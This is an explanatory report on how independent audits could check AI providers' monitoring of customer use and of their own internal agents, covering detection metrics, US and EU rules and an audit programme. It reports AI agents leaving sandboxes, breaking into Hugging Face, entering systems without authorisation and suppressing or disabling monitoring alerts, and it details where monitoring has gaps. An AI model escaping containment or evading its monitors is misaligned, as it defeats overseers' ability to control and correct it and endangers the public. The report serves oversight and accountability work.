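# Auditing how well AI providers monitor the use of their systems

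## What do AI providers monitor, and why would an outsider need to check it?

AI providers are companies that develop AI systems and offer them to others or use them internally. They forbid some uses of those systems, such as planning violence, writing malware or running covert political campaigns. To enforce these rules, providers use automated and human checks to look for harmful use by customers, which is called usage monitoring. The largest providers now also monitor the AI agents that work inside the company. The records behind both kinds of monitoring are confidential, so customers and regulators mostly have to take a provider's word that it detects and bans misuse. Audits of AI monitoring are new, but other industries use audits to handle this problem. In an audit, an independent examiner reviews the non-public evidence, tests it against stated criteria and issues a formal conclusion.

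### One conversation, from first message to statistics

A customer could spend a week asking a chatbot for a script that opens social-media accounts, then for two hundred short posts about an election, then for advice on when to publish them, and no single request would be alarming.

The first check runs while the model is answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise specific kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides Claude's replies, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists similar tools for ChatGPT: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching,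 which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

The election customer may well get past all of this, because the harm lies in the pattern across messages. Both companies therefore look at accounts as well as messages. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations, and Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in activity, with how accounts typically behave. How much a provider can see at this level depends partly on the customer. Many businesses build products on Claude through its programming interface (API), and Anthropic lets them choose whether to include an identifier for each end user. Without identifiers, Anthropic has a harder time picking out one bad actor among a business's thousands of users.

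Some checks run later, on stored records. For risky areas such as cyber misuse, Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and a further pass checks the summaries for signs of account-level misuse. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of what this can catch, so our customer might be detected at this stage, days after the first request. Investigators also compare the company's records with outside material such as industry reports and hacker forums. In September 2026, however, Anthropic introduced an arrangement that lets large enterprises keep the activity data used for misuse detection in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). An auditor of such an account might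 need the customer's permission as well as the provider's.

When OpenAI's systems flag an exchange, trained reviewers read it with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, then decide whether to dismiss the case, treat it as a violation or send it for closer review. User reports and external notices can also open a case, according to OpenAI's moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026). If reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close all of the user's accounts at once, and the user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small subset of cases more deeply, using structured criteria. If conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

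A case in Canada shows that some of these stages can succeed while others fail. In February 2026 an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured about 25, according to police allegations that Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian minister for AI that automated detection had flagged the suspect's account in June 2025, human reviewers had examined it, and OpenAI had banned it. By her account, the reviewers did not refer it to the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning, which was the threshold at the time. OpenAI has since loosened that criterion, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. She also disclosed that the suspect had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the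 suspect's name became public, despite having a system for spotting repeat violators. The letter is OpenAI's own account of its files, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether reviewers applied the June 2025 threshold as written, or how many similar cases fell just below it.

Finally, monitoring produces statistics. Anthropic uses privacy-preserving analysis to group conversations into broad topic clusters and measure how common particular harms are (its Clio tool is the best-known example). An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, mentions metrics on customers who break the rules, and human reviews that staff queue to check the automated systems. Figures like these, and the dashboards and summaries built on them, are a provider's safety analytics. They are probably the quickest place for an auditor to start, but any gap in the underlying records also affects them.

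### The provider's own agents

An AI agent is a system that works through a task over many steps, running commands and editing files. Providers use their own agents for serious work, including security-critical code, and monitoring these agents is called internal-agent monitoring. Providers use usage monitoring to find people who want the model to do harm, but they use internal-agent monitoring to find a model that exceeds its instructions, for instance by leaving the sealed test environment (the "sandbox") where engineers placed it. Staff then stop the run or withdraw a tool, whereas they would close the account of a harmful user.

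*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the evidence an auditor would want on monitoring after release: logs of access patterns, query content, infrastructure activity and security events, plus incident reports with root causes and remedies. An auditor of internal agents would want nearly the same evidence, with more weight on the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working text a reasoning model produces before it acts. In both settings, if some traffic was not logged, a better classifier cannot make up for the gap.

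The two kinds of monitoring can use the same conversations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to search millions of conversations for signs that the model, rather than the user, behaved badly. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. So an auditor told that a provider "reviews millions of conversations" should ask what the reviewers were looking for.

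### Coverage, recall, precision and escalation

Four terms describe how well monitoring works. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitoring examines. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, out of those it examines. Precision is the share of flagged cases that prove harmful on review. Escalation means passing a flagged case to people who can ban an account, stop a system or inform the authorities.

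In a hypothetical month, a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations and its classifiers examine 800,000, so coverage is 80%. The examined conversations include 100 harmful ones. The classifiers flag 400 conversations, of which 80 are harmful, so recall on the examined conversations is 80% (80 of 100) and precision is 20% (80 of 400). If the unexamined conversations are harmful at the same rate, they include another 25 harmful ones, and the provider has caught 80 of 125, or 64%, which is coverage multiplied by recall. But misuse may well be more common in the unexamined conversations. If 300 of them are harmful, the provider has caught only 80 of 400, or 20%, though its coverage and recall figures are both still 80%.

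Raising recall also tends to lower precision. The provider could make its classifiers more sensitive and flag 4,000 conversations, of which 95 are harmful. Recall would rise to 95%, but precision would fall to about 2%, and the human reviewers would have ten times the work. Anthropic describes a similar tradeoff, writing that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while limiting both computing costs and enforcement against harmless content.

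Real figures are scarce. One comes from METR, a research group that assesses risks from advanced AI, which tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in the summer of 2026. METR estimated that 75 to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). This estimate is an upper limit on coverage, since eligible traffic can still go unexamined, and it does not measure recall.

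In the Tumbler Ridge case, monitoring detected the first account, and the dispute was over the decision not to escalate it. Monitoring missed the second account, but O'Leary's letter does not make clear whether the system never examined the relevant activity (a coverage failure) or examined it and failed to flag it (a recall failure). The two failures need different fixes.

### An audit is a different thing from a model evaluation

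Much of what the public knows about AI safety testing is about model evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks or hostile prompts and record what it does. An evaluation might show that a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for malware. An auditor of the provider's monitoring would start with the two requests the model did not refuse, and check whether the logs captured them, whether a classifier flagged them, how long a reviewer took and what happened to the account.

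Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, verification and auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluation measures or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit, which can use both, is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. They warn that even rigorous testing of a component in isolation can produce a wrong conclusion about the organisation around it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes a related distinction between functional audits, which extend benchmark tests to a system already in use, and operational audits, which examine the surrounding infrastructure, including logging. Auditing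 a provider's monitoring is largely operational work, but it also raises the security question of whether the controls withstand attempts to evade them.

OpenAI's experience gives a practical reason to distinguish monitoring from evaluation. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that its pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. An outsider who saw only good evaluation results would have had little idea that these failures were coming, and no idea whether anyone would notice them.

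### Why publication cannot settle the matter

Brundage and colleagues accept that AI providers could and should publish more, but argue that this would not remove the need for audits. Many of the details that would prove or disprove a safety claim are legitimately confidential. Criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems, and a detailed account of the safeguards would help them evade detection. Other details are trade secrets or customers' data. Even someone with all the information would often need expert judgement to interpret it.

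Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in relying on a company's own assurances. Cohesive teams talk themselves out of doubts, and the company judging its own precautions is also racing to release products, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Outsiders without privileged access don't have that conflict of interest, but they see only the finished product and can't test systems that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues propose that a third party with deep, secure access publish a conclusion others can rely on, at a stated level of assurance.

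The paper covers safety and security in general, but its argument applies unusually well to monitoring. If a provider published a recall of 95% for its malware classifier, a reader who wanted to check the figure would need to know which cases the company counted as harmful, where it found them and where it set the threshold. Disclosing all of this would expose private conversations and show misusers how to evade detection. But a provider could publish the share of its traffic that it examines without helping misusers much, so confidentiality looks like a weaker excuse for withholding that figure, though someone would still have to verify it.

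There is some evidence that outside scrutiny improves safety, but it is indirect. Brundage and colleagues point to government testers in Britain and the United States who found problems that developers fixed before release, but those testers were examining models, not auditing monitoring. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, such as METR, so they have a stake in the proposal. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits cost money, need agreed standards to audit against, and can go out of date within days or weeks as systems change.

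Few providers had volunteered for such checks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents that set out how companies will manage severe risks. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, for a sentence placing its framework under the company's general audit procedures. Anthropic received 25% and Google DeepMind 10%. Commitments to outside review were more common but narrow. OpenAI promised third-party validation of its security controls and outside stress-testing of its safeguards, but did not commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

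### Should outsiders presume that internal use is unmonitored?

Outsiders had even less to check for internal agents, because companies had made hardly any claims about monitoring them by early 2025. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (Steven Adler, 2025) proposed assuming that a company cannot see all the ways its models are being used internally unless it specifically says otherwise. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI and later became one of Brundage's co-authors, noted that companies were using unreleased models to write security code and analyse safety tests, so a misbehaving model could weaken the systems meant to contain it. He thought AI companies were closer to laboratories handling new pathogens, where a lapse inside can affect people outside, than to carmakers, which can test a faulty prototype on their own grounds without endangering the public. He asked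 companies, as a minimum, to log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. Later, they would need controls that could intervene while an agent was still working.

His evidence was a review of public materials, and he presumed that any monitoring they didn't mention did not exist. That is a fair way to place the burden of proof on the companies, but it does not show that they had no monitoring in April 2025.

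Three of them have since disclosed how they monitor their own agents, and Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares their disclosures as of 30 October 2026. OpenAI described a system with four layers: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewer model that reads the conversation and chain of thought, an investigating agent that reconstructs the case and, for sensitive work, a comparison with network logs. The company expanded the system after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI now claims that, for its most capable models, it monitors every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), every evaluation and every environment with tools.

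OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). The result is encouraging but has an obvious weakness, since the company had expanded the system in response to that same incident. A September case is better evidence because it happened live. A model in training reached the open internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, though the timings in both cases come from OpenAI.

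In an August 2026 risk report summarised by Diario TI, Anthropic described automated review of internal transcripts after the fact, using models weaker than the ones being monitored. It said most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but gave no percentages. It samples only 0.2% of some traffic, including the traffic that contained the incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude models entered real systems without authorisation. At that rate, a single transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of review, and an incident spread over 100 transcripts has less than a 20% chance of having any of them reviewed, if the draws are independent.

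Google DeepMind's plan of June 2026 treats agents as possible disloyal insiders and proposes to measure monitoring by coverage, detection ability and response time, terms close to those used above. A prototype had reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, and the company attributed most flagged events to the agent's misunderstanding or overeagerness. It did not say which of the planned measures were already in use. All three companies rely heavily on reading the chain of thought, and all three warn that this may become less reliable. Meta is not included in this comparison, but it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the pilot on risks from internal agents behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

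Adler's presumption still holds, on its own terms, for any provider that has published nothing. For the three providers that have published something, it makes more sense to apply it to each stream of traffic separately. OpenAI, for example, has a monitor on its frontier training runs and, according to the company, an alarm that reaches a person at any hour. It also monitors internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, but Diario TI reports that the alerts to human responders are switched off there.

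## Which rules call for such an audit, and what counts as adequate?

Auditors judge what they find against criteria. For monitoring, there are three candidates: the provider's own published safety framework, duties set by law, and a standard written by someone independent. Suppose an auditor confirmed that OpenAI had switched off the alerts on its internal Codex traffic. That would count as a failure only if OpenAI had promised that a person would respond to such alerts, or if a law or a recognised standard required it.

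### One company, three sets of criteria

A hypothetical provider's classifiers examine 60% of its API traffic. Alerts wait two days for a human reviewer, and nobody has ever measured recall. The provider's safety framework contains the sentence "we monitor use of our models and respond appropriately to misuse".

The provider passes an audit against that sentence, because it does monitor and an auditor would struggle to prove that two days is inappropriate. If the provider had promised in its framework that classifiers examine all API traffic and that a person reads every alert within 24 hours, the auditor could fail it on both counts. The missing recall figure wouldn't matter under either wording, because the provider never promised to measure recall.

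If an audit uses legal duties as its criteria, the result depends on what the law requires. The American laws described below mostly require a company to publish a framework, follow it and not mislead people about it. Under these laws, an auditor could fail our provider for having no framework or for telling the public that it monitors "all" traffic, but not for examining only 60% of traffic. A law can go further, as the EU's Digital Services Act already does by requiring yearly audits of the largest online platforms against duties that the law itself sets.

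An independent standard could set a minimum. If it required 95% coverage and a recall test every quarter, our provider would fail on both, whatever it had promised in its framework. Of the three, only such a standard would let an auditor call the monitoring inadequate when the company had kept its commitments and broken no law. No agreed standard for AI monitoring exists yet.

### Illinois requires an audit from 2028

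Illinois has gone furthest by requiring annual independent audits of "large frontier developers" under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main models for the Illinois law, do not require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

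The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies, from 1 January 2028, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with that section of the Act. Because the section requires each company to follow its own framework, the promises a company makes there in effect become legal criteria.

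The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, but monitoring of customers' use is not explicitly one of them. An auditor could examine it under the item on mitigations, if the company lists monitoring as one, or under the item on identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. There is a stronger basis for auditing how the company monitors its internal agents. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight mechanisms, and a company could hardly describe its approach to that without discussing its monitors.

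The Act's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and a frontier model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
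- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight dead and about 25 injured, would fall below the threshold, and the list doesn't include planning a shooting with a chatbot's help. The cyberattack item covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes a criminal who uses a model to write ransomware and then directs the attack himself. Fraud that a person directs is excluded for the same reason, and covert political campaigns are not on the list. An Illinois audit could therefore be thorough and still leave out most of the misuse that a provider's safety team handles in an ordinary week, unless the provider had voluntarily included those harms in its framework.

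The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company published. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the material on its premises. If the company promises in its framework that classifiers examine all traffic from a given model, the logs that would show whether they do seem clearly necessary. The auditor has a much weaker claim to those logs if the framework doesn't cover monitoring.

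The auditor's report must describe whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which would let a reader see whether the auditor had tested the monitoring or only read the policy on it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

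Those redactions could remove most of what a reader would want to know about monitoring. A company may black out material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity or public safety, and a list of unmonitored traffic could qualify on all three grounds. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the same concerns allow. State officials can also ask for the report, but only with redactions. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have some. But the Act gives officials no clear right to obtain them.

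The yearly audit leaves out a section that is particularly relevant to monitoring. That section requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore examine how a company identifies such incidents without having a mandate to check whether it reported them on time. Oddly, Illinois sets a higher bar for federal rules, which a company may follow instead only if they require audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment.

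Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A company that violates its own framework, or fails to have the audit done, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published report will probably worry companies more than the fine.

### California regulates auditors but does not require an audit

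California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and was the model for the others. The Illinois law closely follows its definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so SB 53 covers monitoring in the same indirect way, through a framework that the company writes and must then follow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also provides for civil penalties and for companies to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, which are exempt from public-records law. But these summaries are the company's own account of its precautions, and no auditor has checked them.

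A year later Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts to help identify standards.

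SB 813 explicitly does not require any AI company to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. It also gives auditors no right to anyone's records. A recognised organisation reports yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, not on its findings about particular companies. A company's main incentive to be audited is that, if someone sues claiming that an AI system caused harm, a court may treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence.

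An earlier draft of the bill went further. According to a California Assembly analysis, it included a new state commission on AI standards and two kinds of audit, one against state law and the other against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has neither the commission nor the second kind of audit. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could cover monitoring if the company's SB 53 framework promises it, but the auditor would then be checking the company against its own commitments.

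AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open it by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The public can report an auditor's misconduct through the register, and auditors must meet rules on independence. The audited company receives the report, with a signed statement that the auditor followed the law. These rules protect a company from buying a worthless audit, but they do little for outsiders who want to know the result.

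### New York, Brussels and Washington

New York's amended RAISE Act follows the pattern of SB 53. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the two with parts of the EU's AI Act as laws that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Cooley reads Illinois SB 315 as adding independent verification. A New Yorker who doubted a company's account of its monitoring could check it against little besides the company's other publications.

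The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers monitoring more directly than the American laws do. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories commit to keep gathering information about risks after a model's release, and the Code lists monitoring and filtering of a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards. Signatories also commit to give independent evaluators access to their models but, as with the model evaluations described earlier, this access doesn't include the provider's logs or its reviewers' decisions. Each company sends its framework and its reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

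The White House Accord is the loosest of the arrangements. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Its provisions on internal controls and outside auditors could cover monitoring, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

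A federal law might change these requirements the most. Representatives of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It would set uniform national rules on audits, risk frameworks and incident reporting, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, describes the bill's central test as the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Competing licensed organisations would judge companies by that test, using methods they could keep improving, and the government could revoke the licence of any organisation whose work proved unreliable.

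This comes closest to an independent standard, since an auditor could fail a company that had fully followed its framework if its monitoring still left a catastrophic risk poorly controlled. The licensed auditors would largely decide what "adequate" meant. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent.

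A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But on 10 September, the day after Newsom signed the California bills, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled.

| Rule | Does it reach monitoring? | Auditor's right to non-public records | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Internal use, yes; customers' use if the framework includes it | Yes, if "reasonably necessary" | The company; redacted copy to the state and the public |
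| California SB 53 | Through the company's framework | No audit required | No audit report; the state gets confidential risk summaries |
| California SB 813 | Only where state law does | None; audits are voluntary | No rule on audit findings |
| California AB 1405 | Only where state law does | Sets duties for auditors, not companies | The audited company |
| New York RAISE Act | Through the company's framework | No audit required | No audit report |
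| EU Code of Practice | Yes, after a model's release | Outside evaluators get access to models | The EU AI Office gets the company's own reports |
| White House Accord | Possibly, as an internal control | None enforceable | No legal duty to report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Possibly, as a mitigation | None unless enacted | Nobody unless enacted |

### A vague promise is easy to keep

For now, an audit would most likely judge a company against its own framework. The main weakness of this approach is that the company decides how strict the standard is. Anthropic's statement that most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring would be true even if only 51% of it did. Its practice of sampling 0.2% of some traffic would satisfy a promise to "sample" that traffic. An auditor could be certain that the company had kept such a promise and still learn almost nothing about whether the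 monitoring works.

Companies also have an incentive to make vague promises. If two companies each examine 97% of their traffic, and one promised 100% while the other promised "appropriate monitoring", the first has a deviation on its record and, in Illinois, possibly a penalty, unless the auditor decides that 97% is substantial compliance. The second gets a clean report. A lawyer advising either company before 2028 would presumably recommend the second wording, so the audit requirement could make frameworks less informative than they are now.

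Defenders of auditing against frameworks can reply that nothing better exists yet. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce cited the lack of objective standards for AI auditing when she opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, she called the bill premature and warned that a register without such standards would breed distrust. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, sees the opposite danger, that detailed rules written into law will soon be out of date because AI moves faster than any law. For example, a minimum of 95% coverage might look strict this year but miss the worst misuse next year if it had moved to the other 5%.

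Bennett's argument is a good reason to be modest about what the first audits can conclude, but a weak reason to delay them. Even an audit against a vague framework can catch a company that does not do what it claims, and providers' claims about monitoring are now almost entirely unchecked. The Illinois law also offers some ways to address the problem of vague frameworks. A framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so a monitoring standard, once somebody writes one, could become part of the audit without a new law. A company that materially weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor could also note in the detailed assessment of internal controls that a promise was too vague to test, which would at least take away the benefit of making it vague.

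### California's suit against OpenAI

California has acted against weak monitoring without an audit. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested models without the "safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

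Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company in October, and the complaint relies on OpenAI's own report of losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This could discourage other companies from monitoring, since a company that monitored less would have had fewer incidents to report. Regular audits would weaken that incentive, because an auditor can fault a company for failing to monitor.

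OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes to trial, the judge will have no agreed standard for deciding how much monitoring was "necessary".

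## What would an auditor have to check?

An auditor can find out what a provider's monitoring consists of, and whether each part works, without an agreed standard. Auditors call each part a control, meaning a rule, tool or procedure meant to prevent or catch problems. Their plan of work, called the audit programme, lists the controls with the questions and evidence for each. A programme for usage monitoring could follow a case from the customer's first message up to the board of directors, and would need to cover at least eight controls. Providers have published little about how these controls fail, so an auditor would have to think of plausible failures and test for them.

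### Every product and channel

The auditor first needs a list of every product through which people can use the provider's models. For a large provider, that might include a consumer app, a business version, an API, a coding tool, a voice mode and trial products that only a few customers have. The safety team can supply a list, but it will include only the products that team knows about. Billing records, the register of API keys and logs from the servers that run the models are better evidence because other teams keep them for other purposes.

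The auditor can then compare volumes. If the servers handled 50 million conversations on a given day and the classifiers received 46 million, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 4 million. They might come from a product that the provider acquired with a smaller company and never connected to its monitoring, or from a voice feature whose recordings the text classifiers can't read. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that monitoring covers most of the company's internal and external deployment settings. An auditor would ask which settings that leaves out and how much traffic they carry.

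### Traffic that nobody stores or reviews

Some records are missing because a zero-retention contract requires the provider to delete a business customer's prompts and the model's answers as soon as the model has replied. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this. Classifiers can still run while the model is answering, but the provider can't review the text later. The customer who spread an election campaign over a week of harmless-looking requests would probably escape detection under such a contract, because the harm was visible only across the stored requests.

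Customers can also reach a model through a cloud company's platform. Depending on the contract, the cloud company may run the model on its own servers and keep the logs, and the developer may see little more than how much customers use the model. Each company could then assume the other is looking for misuse.

For both kinds of traffic, the auditor would want a list of every exemption, showing its volume, the reason and who approved it. The auditor would also want the clauses in the cloud contracts that specify who monitors what. The auditor could then pick some exempt customers and check whether they meet the provider's own conditions. For example, a hospital might have obtained an exemption for one application that handles patient records, but the provider might have applied it to the hospital's whole account, including a public chatbot.

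A provider can reduce the gap by keeping only the alert from a live classifier (the time, the account and the type of harm) and none of the text. The auditor could then count the alerts and check whether anyone acted on them, but could not judge whether they were correct or search for cases the classifier missed. Sending agreed test prompts through an exempt account would at least show whether an alert arrives. The auditor would also need to check how much traffic is exempt and who can get an exemption, since a careful misuser who can choose between channels will choose the one without records.

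### Detection rules and who can change them

A small change to a detection rule can make misuse seem to fall. Suppose a classifier gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, and the provider sends everything above 0.7 to reviewers. If an engineer raises the cut-off to 0.8 because the reviewers have a backlog, flags might fall by half overnight, and a manager looking at the dashboard could conclude that misuse had halved. Typically, this happens because the engineer meant the change to last a week and nobody reversed it.

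An auditor would have to check the log of changes to the monitoring rules, which should show who made each change, who approved it, why, and what tests they ran before and after. The auditor could also find the weeks in which flags dropped sharply and check whether a rule had changed. It matters just as much who has permission to edit the rules. Someone responsible for the cost of human review, or for a product's growth, should not be able to loosen a rule alone. For internal-agent monitoring, the auditor would also have to check whether the agents themselves can edit the rules, since OpenAI has disclosed that some of its own agents could suppress alerts.

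An auditor could test one promise OpenAI has made on this subject. In her letter to the Canadian minister for AI, O'Leary committed the company to "periodically assessing the thresholds used by our automated systems" for detecting potential violence. The auditor would ask for the dates of those assessments, the data used in them and any changes that followed.

### Reviewers' workload and consistency

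OpenAI's description of its review process doesn't include how many cases each reviewer handles or how often two reviewers agree, but an auditor could get both figures.

An auditor can estimate reviewers' workload from case timestamps. Ten reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on cases have 4,200 minutes between them. If they close 1,400 cases a day, they spend an average of three minutes on each, which is enough for a short exchange but not for a conversation of several hundred messages. A typical failure would be for reviewers under pressure to dismiss a case after reading only the flagged message, even though the company's policy tells them to read the surrounding conversation.

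To measure consistency, the auditor could give two reviewers the same 200 cases without showing either the other's decisions. Suppose each escalates 20 cases, and they agree on 170 easy dismissals but only 10 escalations. They agree on 90% of the cases, yet each dismissed half of the cases the other thought serious. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Two people who each escalated 10% of cases at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. At that level, whether a dangerous user's case is escalated depends heavily on which reviewer sees it.

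### Escalation thresholds

To check escalation, the auditor needs to know what the criteria were on a given date, who applied them and who could overrule the result. OpenAI's published wording has changed. In an earlier post, quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism, the company said it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026 it said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The newer wording sounds firmer and broader, but the auditor would need the case files to see whether decisions also changed.

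The most useful files cover cases that were investigated in depth but went no further. In each one, the auditor would look for the reviewer's recommendation, the final decision and a written reason for any difference between them. A typical failure is a file that records a recommendation to call the police and a decision not to, but gives no reason for the decision.

Outsiders can test some kinds of escalation without seeing the company's records. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found in October 2026 that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. A tester can control both the teen's account and the parent's and wait for the alert. Nobody can responsibly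 test police referrals this way, because a successful test would send officers after an invented threat, so the auditor has to rely on the company's records for those.

### Bans and repeat offenders

After a ban, the auditor would check how long the company took to close the account, whether it closed the user's other accounts, and whether the user came back. To do this, the auditor would compare the list of bans with account records that show shared email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards or devices. Auditors separately assess whether a control like this would achieve its purpose if it worked as described (design effectiveness) and whether it did work as described throughout a period (operating effectiveness).

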